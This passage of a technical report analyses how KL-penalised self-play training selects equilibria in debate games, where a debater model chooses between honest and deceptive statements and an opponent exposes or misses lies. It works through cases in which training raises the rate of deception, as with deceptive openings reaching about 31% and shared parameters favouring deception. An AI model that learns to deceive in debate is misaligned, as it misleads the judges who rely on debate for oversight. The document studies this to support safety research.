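Above the threshold, the only general guarantee is that the error is at most τR_H. Weed shows that this slow phase can occur, using an example in which one action is best and all the others are worse by Δ. With 1,000 actions and Δ = 0.02, the best action still has less than 10% probability at τ = 0.0043. The uniform reference gives the best action a probability of only 1/1,000, so log 999 corresponds to L. Similarly, a reference that disfavours honesty by 20 nats is like a uniform choice among 485 million actions, only one of which is honest.

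A near tie makes Δ tiny and the temperature threshold very low. Weed therefore gives a version of the bound that groups all corners within a tolerance t of the optimum and uses the gap between this group and the other corners. The error in the objective is then at most t plus an exponentially small term. This is useful when a near-optimal solution is enough, but if honesty and deception fall in the same group, the bound doesn't constrain the choice between them.

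Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, start from a similar slow bound for a single learner making a sequence of decisions. With a KL penalty, the loss of reward is at most τ times the divergence from the reference to the nearest optimal policy, weighting each situation by how often that policy reaches it. They then prove that the loss falls as exp(−Δ/τ), apart from factors that are powers of τ, where Δ depends on the decision problem, and that no faster rate is possible.

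### Slower convergence in games

In a game, the opponent's strategy also changes with the temperature, and at a mixed equilibrium the gaps between the actions in use go to zero. The equilibrium then typically lies at a distance proportional to τ from its limit. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) uses the following game to study the error that a positive temperature leaves:

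| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | N | 1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Take N = 10. In equilibrium, player 1 plays the rows with probabilities (1/3, 2/3, 0) and player 2 plays the columns with probabilities (0, 2/3, 1/3). With uniform references, row 3 and column 1 have negligible probability at low temperatures. Row 1 then earns 1 − 3y_3 more than row 2, so the odds formula requires

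log(x_1 / x_2) = (1 − 3y_3) / τ.

Near the limit, the left-hand side is about log(1/2), so y_3 ≈ 1/3 + 0.231τ. The same calculation for player 2 gives x_1 ≈ 1/3 − 0.231τ. Solving the equations numerically gives x_1 = 0.314 at τ = 0.1 and x_1 = 0.331 at τ = 0.01. If player 1's reference played row 2 twice as often as row 1, the order-τ term in y_3 would be zero.

Row 3's probability falls much faster, like exp(−1/τ), because the row earns 1 less than the others against player 2's limiting strategy. In general, an excluded action's probability falls exponentially in 1/τ if the action earns strictly less than the best actions against the opponent's limiting strategy, as carelessness does in the careless-opponent game. If the action ties with the best ones, its probability can fall only in proportion to τ.

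Moon's game with player 1's reference at 0.9 contains both cases, because column 1 loses strictly in the limit and column 2 ties. The slow fading of column 2, whose probability is about 1.10τ, also slows player 1's convergence. By player 2's odds formula, the probability of column 2 relative to column 3 is exp(−(3/4 − p)/τ), where p is the probability of row 1. Setting this equal to 1.10τ gives

3/4 − p ≈ τ log(1/(1.10τ)).

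The distance to the limit therefore shrinks somewhat more slowly than τ. Getting within 0.01 of the limit requires a temperature of about 0.0016. In the careless-opponent game, with the same references as before, about 0.14 is enough. Payoffs in both games range from 0 to 1, so a trainer can't choose the temperature from the payoff scale alone.

### Bounds on equilibrium error

Published guarantees for games mostly concern how much the players could gain by deviating. We can calculate this exactly for a regularized equilibrium. By the odds formula, u_i − τ log(x_i/ρ_i) is the same for every action, so player 1's largest possible gain is

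τ [max_i log(x_i / ρ_i) − KL(x‖ρ)].

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) gives an exact expression of this kind for entropy penalties in games with any number of players. Each player's gain is at most τ log(1/ρ_i), where i is the action with the largest ratio x_i/ρ_i. With uniform references and an M × N payoff matrix, the two players' gains therefore sum to at most τ(log M + log N).

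*Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization in continuous games* (Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rate is tight. Its upper and lower bounds on the worst case over finite games agree up to a constant factor. The proof reduces the two-player problem to two separate single-player problems. The combined gain can be smaller in individual games, such as the three-by-three game above, where it is only about 0.46τ at low temperatures, compared with a bound of 2.20τ.

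For continuous action sets, the dimensions of the sets replace the logarithms. If payoffs are smooth and the equilibrium uses a few well-separated actions, Nguyen and colleagues find an error of τ(d_x + d_y)/2 plus a term of order τ², where d_x and d_y are the dimensions of the players' action sets. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit temperature that is low enough to keep what any player can gain by changing strategy below a chosen limit. This temperature depends on the volume of a small ball of actions. If such a ball fills a thousandth of the action set and payoffs span an interval of length 1, a temperature of about 0.0024 guarantees that no player can gain more than 0.1.

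Like Gambit's stopping rule, all these bounds concern equilibrium error, which can be small even when the players are far from the selected equilibrium. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) describes one of its lemmas as bounding the distance between the regularized and original equilibria, but the lemma's inequalities bound the difference in value. Cen and colleagues can guarantee a small equilibrium error even if the game has many equilibria, because their guarantee doesn't specify which equilibrium the players approach.

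Lower temperatures also require more computation. Cen and colleagues' bound on the number of steps needed to reach the regularized equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ. *Nash Policy Gradient* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that shrinking the penalty towards zero often makes training unstable.

### Rare prompts

Language-model training averages over many prompts. One might expect a prompt that makes up a millionth of the training data to need a temperature a million times lower, because its payoffs contribute so little to the average. For a policy that can behave differently on every prompt, this is wrong. If prompt q has frequency m_q, the debater maximizes

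Σ_q m_q [expected payoff on q − τ KL(policy on q ‖ reference on q)].

A prompt's frequency multiplies both its payoff and its penalty, so it cancels from the best response on that prompt. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this for a single learner by splitting the average into a separate problem for each prompt. It also holds for two debaters who both see the prompt, because their softmax equations then hold separately for each prompt. The cancellation requires the same weights on both terms. If the trainer weighted payoffs by frequency but gave every prompt's penalty the same weight, the exponent would be m_qΔ/τ, and rare prompts would need lower temperatures.

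A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can't adjust its behaviour on each one freely. In the extreme case, it must have the same probability of deception on every prompt. Its log odds of deception are then the average reference log odds minus 1/τ times the average advantage of honesty, with both averages weighted by prompt frequency. Suppose deception earns 0.001 more on 99% of prompts and honesty earns 0.02 more on the remaining 1%. Deception earns 0.00079 more on average, so the model's probability of deception approaches 1 as τ approaches 0, even on the 1% of prompts where a policy free to vary by prompt would be honest.

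*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem that arises when an answer is either valid or invalid and the model can't represent the ideal distribution. In comparing two policies that the model can represent, lowering the temperature τ gives more weight to the difference in their rates of valid answers, which is multiplied by 1/τ, while the difference in their KL divergences stays fixed. Suppose one policy gives varied answers, 95% of them valid, and has a divergence of 1, while another repeats a few answers, 96% of them valid, and has a divergence of 10. Below a temperature of about 0.0011, training favors the repetitive policy, even though its rate of valid answers is only one percentage point higher. The paper presents this collapse onto a few answers as a qualitative prediction.

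With finite sampling, it also matters again how often a prompt appears. A prompt that appears once in a million draws has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a run of 100,000. Even on a common prompt, a gap of 0.02 is hard to detect from verdicts. If each answer wins about half the time, it takes roughly 5,000 debates with each answer to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.01.

Answers that the reference rarely gives raise a similar difficulty. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) studies training that samples answers from the reference and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. A lower temperature increases the weight on good answers only if the sample contains some. It also makes the weights more unequal, so the same number of samples provides less information. If the reference is honest 10% of the time, the effective number of samples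 falls to about a tenth of the actual number as τ goes to zero. If the reference disfavours honesty by 20 nats, a trainer would need about 485 million samples to expect one honest answer.

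## Working out the limit when play takes several turns

The penalty in the selection theorem is the KL divergence from the reference over the rows of the payoff matrix, and in a game with several turns each row is a complete plan for playing the game. Trainers of language models usually apply the penalty to the text the model produces instead, and this can select a different equilibrium.

### Transcripts, decisions and plans

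A transcript is the record of one play of the game, with every participant's moves in order. Let x(m|h) be the probability that the player makes move m at position h, and ρ(m|h) the reference's probability of the same move. A transcript's probability is a product with one factor per move. If we replace the player's strategy with the reference and change nothing else, the other participants' factors stay the same. They cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is the sum of log(x(m|h)/ρ(m|h)) over the player's own moves. Averaging over the transcripts that x produces gives the chain rule:

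KL(transcripts under x ‖ transcripts under ρ) = Σ_h P(h) KL(x(·|h) ‖ ρ(·|h)),

where P(h) is the probability that play under x reaches position h.

A penalty on whole transcripts therefore equals the sum of the penalties at each decision, weighted by how often the current strategy reaches that decision. The penalty is the same whether we treat a statement as one move or as 400 token choices.

This agreement fails under other weights, such as Leal's equal weighting of decisions or weights based on how often the reference reaches each one. Both kinds of weights stay fixed when the player changes an early move, so the player incurs no extra penalty for then reaching decisions with larger penalties more often.

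When play takes several turns, rewarding entropy is also no longer equivalent to penalizing divergence from a reference that chooses uniformly at each decision. Suppose a player can either stop or continue and then choose between two moves, and all three possible transcripts earn the same payoff. The highest-entropy strategy gives each transcript probability 1/3, so it continues two thirds of the time. The uniform reference continues half the time. Every strategy is optimal here, so the KL limit also continues half the time.

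### A two-step example

Suppose a debater makes an opening statement and then a closing one. The reference policy opens honestly 90% of the time and deceptively 10% of the time. 20% of its continuations remain optimal after an honest opening, and 80% do after a deceptive one. Every mixture of the optimal transcripts is also optimal.

By the conditioning rule for matrix games, the limit is the reference distribution restricted to optimal transcripts and renormalized. Under the reference, optimal transcripts that open honestly have total probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and those that open deceptively have 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. In the limit, the debater therefore opens deceptively with probability 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, which is about three times as often as under the reference.

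The penalty at each decision gives the same answer. After an honest opening, the cheapest optimal continuation costs log(1/0.2), or about 1.61, in divergence. After a deceptive opening it costs log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If q is the probability of a deceptive opening, the total divergence is

q log(q/0.1) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.9) + 0.22q + 1.61(1 − q).

The total is about 1.47 when q = 0.1, which matches the reference's opening. Raising q to 0.31 lowers the total to 1.35, because departing from the reference in the opening avoids a larger departure in the closing statement.

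Suppose an optimal continuation earns 1 and any other earns 0. The table shows how the probability of a deceptive opening varies with temperature when the debater considers both the payoff and the penalty of the closing statement in choosing its opening, and when it considers only the payoff.

| Temperature | Later penalty counted | Later penalty ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.174 |
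| 0.2 | 0.302 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.100 |
| Limit | 0.308 | 0.100 |

At high temperatures the columns have similar values, because in both cases honest openings often lead to poor continuations. At low temperatures the continuations are almost always optimal, and both openings earn nearly 1. The later penalty still affects the odds, because it is divided by the temperature in the odds formula.

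Suppose a chance event follows the honest opening. The judge asks one of two questions, each half the time, and the reference continues optimally with probability 0.8 after one and 0.05 after the other. The debater can't make the easier question more likely, so its expected penalty is the average of the two penalties, which is log(1/0.2) because 0.2 is the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.05. The honest opening's weight is therefore still 0.18. Restricting the reference's transcripts to the optimal ones would give the wrong answer, because it would replace 0.2 with the arithmetic mean, 0.425.

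A penalty on whole plans can give yet another answer. Suppose the chance of an optimal continuation after an honest opening is again 20%, but the opening now draws one of two replies at random, and the reference's instructions for the two are independent. The transcript penalty applies only to the reply that occurs, so the debater still opens deceptively 31% of the time. Under the plan penalty, an optimal plan must contain a good instruction for each reply. Honest plans therefore have weight 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, against 0.08 for deceptive ones, and the debater opens deceptively 69% of the time.

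In general, when the reference chooses independently at each position, the smallest KL divergence from it among mixtures of plans that produce a given behaviour is a weighted sum of the divergences at each decision. Each weight is the probability that the player's own earlier moves allow the decision to be reached, which doesn't depend on the opponent's moves.

### A single learner over many steps

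Jhaveri and colleagues prove a general version of the transcript result for a single learner with finitely many states and actions. The learner collects rewards indefinitely, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure, which gives the discounted share of time the learner spends taking each action in each state. As the temperature vanishes, this measure converges to the optimal one with the smallest divergence from the reference, with each state's divergence weighted by the time spent there.

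The proof uses the same one-line comparison as in linear programming: at every temperature, the penalized solution has a divergence no larger than that of any optimal solution. The proof of uniqueness uses a lemma that the weighted divergence is strictly convex over all distributions on states and actions. This lemma is too strong, because the divergence is linear between two distributions that have the same choices in every state but different state frequencies. The theorem still holds because it only concerns behaviour from a fixed starting distribution, where two policies that make the same choices in every state they both visit also visit the same states equally often.

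The numerical example has three states, two actions, a uniform reference and γ = 0.9. Both actions are optimal in the first state, but the learned policy chooses only one of them. That action lets the learner act more uniformly later, which lowers the total divergence.

According to Jhaveri and colleagues, the limit removes the other action entirely, but the exact limit can't. Each later step adds at most log 2 to the divergence from a uniform choice between two actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later steps together add at most (0.9/0.1) log 2 = 9 log 2. The odds of one optimal action over the other therefore never exceed 2⁹, or 512, and the less likely action has a probability of at least 1/513, about 0.2%. The survival result for matrix games also holds here, but the guaranteed probability can be too small to see on a plot.

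An action that the reference almost never takes can become common in the same way. Jhaveri and colleagues consider a designer who discourages an action, such as using a controversial phrase, by giving it a low reference probability. The limit may still favour the action if the learner can follow the reference exactly after taking it but must depart from the reference after any alternative. Suppose the reference takes the action 1% of the time, and any alternative is followed by ten more turns, at each of which only half of the reference's choices are optimal. Without discounting, the odds of the discouraged action rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the learner takes it about 91% of the time in the limit.

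They remove this effect with the two temperatures described earlier, τ_v for estimating values and τ for choosing actions. In the two-step example, both openings are optimal, so the debater keeps the reference's 10% rate of deceptive openings. More precisely, the odds of a deceptive opening at low temperatures are about

(1/9) × 4^(τ_v/τ).

The probability is 31% when the temperatures are equal and 18% when τ_v is half as large, and it approaches 10% as the ratio of τ_v to the other temperature goes to zero. Discounting also lowers the probability, but less sharply. A weight of 0.9 on later penalties changes the exponent to 0.9 and gives 28%.

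The choice can also affect risk. In another of their examples, one optimal action always returns 2, while another returns 0 or 4 with equal probability. The two methods produced different distributions of returns with the same average.

Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the two-temperature method converges, but they don't show how small the temperatures must be for a given accuracy. Their theorem also doesn't extend directly to games. In the three-row game from the earlier sections, every row earns the value of the game against player 2's optimal strategy, so restricting a uniform reference to these rows leaves it unchanged. But playing each row a third of the time isn't optimal, because it loses 1/3 against column 2.

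### Two players who affect each other's penalties

In a game with several turns, each player's moves can change which decisions the opponent has to make, and so the opponent's penalty. Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, charge both players along the path that they jointly produce. Let u(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff, and K_1(x, y) and K_2(x, y) the two players' divergences, with each decision weighted by the probability that play reaches it. The penalized payoff is

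u(x, y) − τK_1(x, y) + τK_2(x, y).

Player 1 maximizes this payoff and player 2 minimizes it. Each player now gains when the opponent has to depart from its reference.

We assume the game is finite, both players remember their own moves and observations, and both references have full support. We can use the products of a player's own move probabilities along each path as coordinates for that player's strategy. Leal notes that the equilibria form a convex set in these coordinates. The penalized payoff is concave in player 1's coordinates and convex in player 2's, so an equilibrium (x_τ, y_τ) exists.

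Write G = K_2 − K_1, and let z and w be any optimal strategies of players 1 and 2 in the original game. Neither player can gain by switching to them:

u(z, y_τ) + τG(z, y_τ) ≤ u(x_τ, y_τ) + τG(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ u(x_τ, w) + τG(x_τ, w).

Now compare the two ends. Since z is optimal, u(z, y_τ) is at least v, and since w is optimal, u(x_τ, w) is at most v. Hence

G(z, y_τ) ≤ G(x_τ, w).

If x_τ and y_τ converge to x̄ and ȳ along a sequence of temperatures going to zero, then x̄ and ȳ must be optimal, because the divergences are bounded and so a deviation in the original game can gain at most a constant times τ. G is continuous, so G(z, ȳ) ≤ G(x̄, w). Setting w = ȳ shows that x̄ maximizes G against ȳ among player 1's optimal strategies. Setting z = x̄ shows that ȳ minimizes G against x̄ among player 2's optimal strategies.

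The limit is therefore an equilibrium of a second game, in which the players may use only their optimal strategies from the original game and each player's payoff is the opponent's penalty minus their own.

If K_1 depends only on x and K_2 only on y, each player's choice in the second game affects only their own penalty. Player 1 minimizes K_1 and player 2 minimizes K_2, so we recover the two projections. This happens in a matrix game with a single simultaneous move, and in a longer game if the penalty applies to whole plans.

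When the penalties don't separate, the limit can be far from a projection. Suppose the debater makes only an opening statement, again with a reference that is honest 90% of the time, and the opponent then replies. Both openings earn the game's value if the opponent replies well. Half of the opponent's reference replies to an honest opening are good enough, but only 5% of those to a deceptive one. Replying well therefore requires a divergence of log 2 after an honest opening and log 20 after a deceptive one. In the second game, this divergence is added to the debater's payoff, which multiplies the odds of deception by 20/2 = 10, from 1/9 to 10/9. The debater then deceives about 53% of the time, although the optimal strategy nearest its reference is the reference itself, which deceives 10% of the time.

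A trainer may instead penalize each debater for its own divergence without rewarding it for the opponent's. Adding the two players' conditions, as in the matrix proof, then shows that each player's limit strategy minimizes that player's own penalty against the opponent's limit strategy. In this example, the debater again deceives 10% of the time.

This version can have several limits, because the penalized game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose each player first chooses left or right, with a uniform reference, and whenever their choices differ, both face a decision whose only good move has a reference probability of 1/1,000. Both players want to avoid that decision, and they can do so by both favouring left or both favouring right.

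The effect is smaller in Kuhn poker. With uniform references, counting only player 1's penalty gives the bluffing rate of 0.216 from earlier. When player 1 holds the jack, betting instead of passing lowers player 2's expected penalty by about 0.32, because player 2's response to a bet when holding the queen is mixed and so close to the uniform reference. In the second game, this makes bluffing less attractive and lowers the rate to about 0.210.

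*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* treats the reach-weighted projection as a conjecture for games with several turns. The argument above proves it for a player penalized only for their own divergence, if the opponent has just one optimal strategy. Otherwise, we have to solve the second game.

### Positions that play never reaches

The second game may have several equilibria, but they all produce the same distribution of transcripts. Suppose two strategies are both best for player 1 against ȳ. If they chose differently at a position that play reaches, some mixture of them would give player 1 a strictly lower penalty than the average of the two, while player 2's penalty would equal the average of its two values. The mixture would then do better than both strategies, which is impossible because both are best. The same argument applies to player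 2. The distribution of transcripts therefore converges as the temperature vanishes, even if the second game doesn't determine what the players would do at positions that play doesn't reach.

The instructions left open are those for positions that play reaches with probability zero, because the divergences there have zero weight. Suppose a debater gets 0 for opening honestly. If the debater opens deceptively, the opponent can expose the lie, which gives the debater −1, or dispute it, which gives the debater −0.2. Both are worse than 0, so the debater is always honest in the limit, and every mixture of the two replies is optimal for the opponent. K_2 is zero for all these mixtures, so the second game doesn't determine which one is selected.

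At any positive temperature, however, the debater occasionally lies and the opponent has to reply. With the transcript penalty, the probability of reaching this position multiplies both the payoff difference and the penalty there. It cancels, just as a prompt's frequency did in the previous section. If the opponent's reference exposes 30% of lies, the odds of exposing one are

(0.3/0.7) exp(0.8/τ),

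so in the limit the opponent exposes every lie.

If the penalty applies to whole plans, the opponent responds to lies differently. The penalty for changing the plan's instruction for this position stays the same however rarely the debater lies, while the instruction's effect on the payoff shrinks exponentially in 1/τ. The opponent therefore keeps its reference and exposes only 30% of lies. The difference never shows up in a transcript between two optimal players, but a debater who lied anyway would lose 1 on average against the first opponent and 0.44 against this one.

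The same distinction exists for quantal response equilibria. Hou and colleagues note that the ordinary logistic version applies to whole plans when a game has several turns. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) defines a version in which players make errors separately at each decision. It shows that in generic games, the logit form of this version selects a single sequential equilibrium as errors vanish.

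A sequential equilibrium assigns beliefs to each information set, which are probabilities over the positions the player might be in. Each player's strategy must be the best way to continue given these beliefs, even at information sets that play never reaches. The beliefs must also be limits of beliefs derived from strategies that give every action positive probability. *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010) states that any convergent sequence of per-decision quantal response equilibria has a sequential equilibrium as its limit. The uniqueness result is for generic games, so it need not apply to games with coincidental payoffs, including many where ties give a player more than one optimal strategy.

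Payoffs in McKelvey and Palfrey's model don't include penalties for departing from a reference. If we multiply their logit weights by the reference probabilities, the two-step example matches the column that ignores later penalties, and its limit is 10%. The transcript penalty gives a limit of 31%, which is also a sequential equilibrium. Later penalties change the payoff of any move by at most a constant times τ, so as τ goes to zero they can't make up for a move being worse by a fixed amount given the player's beliefs.

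These replies are hard to compute numerically because the probability of reaching the positions becomes extremely small. The 2010 paper therefore works with the logarithms of action probabilities. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) still reports that Gambit's solver had trouble reaching the desired accuracy in the paper's test games, even though each had a unique sequential equilibrium.

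Per-decision logit play also depends on how we divide a choice into steps. If options A, B and C are tied, a player who chooses among all three at once picks A a third of the time, but a player who first decides whether to take A, and only then chooses between B and C, picks A half the time. McKelvey and Palfrey compare such predictions with experiments by Schotter and colleagues on games that differ only in inessential ways, and find that the predictions match some of the results. Under the transcript penalty, the chain rule removes this dependence if we divide the reference in the same way, so that it takes A a third of the time at the first step.

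## Checking whether training reaches the selected equilibrium

The selection theorem describes the equilibria of penalized games. The policies a training algorithm produces may approach the regularized equilibrium, circle it, or settle on a different equilibrium of the original game, depending on how the algorithm handles the reference policy and the temperature.

### A fixed reference at a low temperature

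The most direct scheme fixes the reference ρ and the temperature τ and improves both players' policies in steps. Leal tests a version known as magnetic mirror descent. Each player finds the payoff u_i of every action against the opponent's current policy and then updates

log x_i ← c (log x_i + η u_i) + (1 − c) log ρ_i + constant, with c = 1/(1 + ητ),

where η is the step size. If the policies stop changing, this rearranges to log(x_i/ρ_i) = u_i/τ + constant, which is the softmax equation. The players can therefore settle only at the regularized equilibrium, and at a low temperature that lies near the KL projection.

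They may not settle at all. Take matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 and uniform references, and let a and b be the players' log odds of heads, both close to the equilibrium value of 0. One update turns them into roughly c(a + ηb) and c(b − ηa). This rotates the pair and multiplies its distance from equilibrium by c√(1 + η²), so the players converge only if

√(1 + η²) < 1 + ητ.

With a step size of 1, this requires a temperature above 0.41. Below that, the players spiral outwards however long they train. Smaller steps fix this, since for small τ the condition is roughly η < 2τ, but convergence is then slow. The best step size is about τ, which shrinks the distance by a fraction τ²/2 per step. At τ = 0.01, halving the distance takes about 14,000 steps.

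In Cen and colleagues' method, each player responds to a prediction of the opponent's next policy instead of its current policy. This lets the step size stay near the inverse of the largest payoff as the temperature τ falls, so the number of steps grows like 1/τ rather than 1/τ².

### A falling temperature

A trainer can also start at a high temperature and lower it gradually. At a high temperature the regularized equilibrium is close to the reference, so players who start at the reference are already near their target. Zeng and colleagues use this to meet the starting condition of their convergence proof. As the temperature falls, the players follow the path of regularized equilibria towards the projection, as long as their distance from the path stays small compared with the temperature.

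The last part of the path takes many steps, because the step counts above apply at every temperature along it. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) says that lowering the penalty gradually would make convergence very slow, and moves the reference instead.

### A moving reference

In this scheme, the temperature stays fixed and the trainer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. The best-known example is regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method used to train DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level.

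Call the period between two copies a round, and suppose the players reach the regularized equilibrium in each one. If y_k is player 2's policy at the end of round k, that round adds Ay_k/τ to player 1's log probabilities. After K rounds,

x_i ∝ ρ_i exp((K/τ) × the average of (Ay_k)_i over the K rounds).

This resembles the softmax equation at temperature τ/K. The original reference loses influence with each round, so the players can approach an exact equilibrium without training at a low temperature. However, the average includes the opponent's play from all earlier rounds, whereas the regularized equilibrium at temperature τ/K depends only on the opponent's current policy.

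Leal conjectures that a moving reference still ends at the KL projection of the first reference. If the first reference is uniform, this projection would be the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

### Averaging methods

Many poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which has no reference policy. For each action, CFR keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the policy did. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals, and its output is the average of all the policies it has played. A variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero and gives later policies more weight in the average.

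These methods drive the exploitability of the average policy to zero, but they use no KL penalty, so the selection theorem doesn't apply to them. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that classical results on self-play mostly concern average policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) points out that the individual policies can cycle around the set of equilibria. It proves that one variant converges to a single point but doesn't identify which one.

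In the careless-opponent game, where honesty beats deception only against a careless opponent, CFR starts both players with a uniform policy. Honesty earns 0.5, deception earns 0 and the debater's policy earns 0.25, so the regret totals are 0.25 for honesty and −0.25 for deception, and the debater is always honest from then on. By the same calculation, the opponent is always careful from then on. All payoffs to the debater are now 0, so its totals stop changing and its average policy approaches complete honesty. This happens because the opponent was careless half the time in the first iteration. If carelessness instead meant missing lies, so that deception did better against a careless opponent, the debater would always deceive after that iteration.

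### Results on solved games

Leal (June 2026) ran these methods on six small games whose equilibria are known exactly, starting from uniform policies. The table gives the probability that identifies each equilibrium, such as the bluffing rate in Kuhn poker.

| Game | Maximum entropy | Moving reference | CFR+ | Weak fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with one safe action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
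| Matching pennies with two safe actions | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Game with a duplicated action | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | no convergence |
| Three-row game | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 | no convergence |
| Game with a two-dimensional optimal set | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.246 | no convergence |
| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 | no convergence |

In the three-row game, where the optimal strategies are (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), more training didn't bring CFR+ closer to the maximum-entropy value of p. Its p rose from 0.272 after 2,000 iterations to 0.283 after 200,000, while its exploitability kept falling. Plain CFR ignores actions with negative totals. When Leal replaced that rule with a softmax, p moved further from the maximum-entropy value, from 0.293 to 0.334. This result doesn't support the common explanation that the rule is why CFR favours sparse strategies.

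Leal attributes the failures of the weak fixed penalty to cycling and notes that longer runs don't remove it. The matching-pennies calculation explains why and suggests that a smaller step would remove the cycling.

Leal then generated 180 random games. Each has a two-by-two core in which both players must mix, plus one to three safe rows whose payoff is always the value of the game. The moving reference cycled in about half of the games with a fixed step, but converged in all of them when Leal scaled the step to the range of payoffs. CFR+ converged in 162. In all 162 of those games, the moving reference reached the maximum-entropy strategy, with a median error of 0.0002, while CFR+ ended at a strategy with lower entropy in 94% of them.

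### Early mistakes accumulate

The careless-opponent game shows that the conjecture is false. Let a be the debater's log odds of honesty and b the opponent's log odds of carelessness. Both references start uniform, so a = b = 0. If the players solve each round exactly, a round changes the log odds to

a ← a + y/τ and b ← b − x/τ,

where x and y are the new probabilities of honesty and carelessness. These equations have to hold together, because x and y depend on the new a and b.

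At τ = 1, the opponent is careless with probability 0.357 after the first round, then 0.226, 0.130 and 0.070. Honesty rises from 0.588 to 0.642, 0.671 and 0.686, and ends near 0.70, compared with 0.50 at the projection of the uniform reference. The next table compares this end point with the one reached under a fixed reference.

| Temperature | Honesty with a fixed reference | Honesty with a moving reference |
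|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.524 | 0.740 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.702 |
| 0.5 | 0.612 | 0.660 |
| 0.2 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| 0.1 | 0.514 | 0.515 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 |

While the opponent is careless, honesty has an advantage, so the debater becomes more honest. With a fixed reference, the debater would return to 50% honesty once the opponent became careful. With a moving reference, the debater keeps the gain because the trainer has copied it into the reference before the advantage disappears. Later rounds add to the gain, and the total stays finite only because the opponent's carelessness dies out.

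At very high temperatures, each round changes the policies only slightly, and the probability of deception times the probability of a careful opponent stays almost constant. This product starts at 1/4 and the opponent ends up always careful, so the probability of deception ends near 1/4. Depending on the temperature, the debater can end anywhere between 50% and 75% honest, and all of these end points are exact equilibria. If the debater's first reference is 70% honest, training with a moving reference at τ = 1 ends with the debater about 82% honest.

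The extra honesty depends on which mistakes the opponent made. If a careless opponent missed lies, deception would rise from 50% to 70% at τ = 1 under the same calculation.

A low temperature in the first round limits the drift. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that solving a round exactly never moves the players farther from any equilibrium. In a matrix game with a KL penalty, this means that KL(x̂‖x) + KL(ŷ‖y) never increases, where x̂ and ŷ are the projections of the first references. After the first round, this sum is at most the gap D_0 − D(τ) from the section on working out the equilibrium, which goes to zero with the temperature. If the first round's temperature is low enough, the players therefore stay close to the projections in all later rounds, whatever the later temperatures are. But such a first round takes as much computation as training with a fixed reference,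 and the moving reference was meant to avoid that computation.

### Games that cannot reveal the drift

Leal's random games agree with the conjecture because of how Leal built them. For any optimal strategy z of player 1, the formula for x after K rounds gives

KL(z‖x) = KL(z‖ρ) − (1/τ) Σ_k z'Ay_k + a constant that doesn't depend on z.

Suppose every column appears in some optimal strategy of player 2. Each column then gives a payoff of exactly v against every optimal z, so the sum is always Kv. The policy's distance to every optimal strategy therefore changes by the same amount, and the optimal strategy nearest to ρ at the start remains the nearest to the policy. If the policy converges to an optimal strategy, it must be that one.

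In the random games, player 2's only optimal strategy mixes both columns, so no early choice by player 2 can favour one optimal strategy of player 1 over another. Any method that converges on these games must therefore reach the projection, whatever the temperature. The 100% success rate confirms that the algorithm works on these games, but not how it behaves when player 2 has a reply that optimal play never uses.

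*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to optimistic multiplicative weights, a method with no penalty. Each player raises the log probability of an action in proportion to its payoff against a prediction of the opponent's policy. If some equilibrium uses every action, the policy converges to the KL projection of its starting point, so the starting policy takes the place of the reference.

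Kuhn poker contains replies that optimal play never uses, such as folding the king, and it is the game in which the moving reference missed the maximum-entropy strategy. In *The Curvature Shadow*, a follow-up by Leal, lowering the penalty weight from 0.80 to 0.18 shrank the gap in the bluffing rate from 0.022 to 0.012. At 0.10, the players cycled. At a fixed weight, the end point was the same after 5,000 iterations as after 80,000. Accumulated early mistakes would produce this pattern, since they depend on the penalty weight and stop growing once the opponent plays well.

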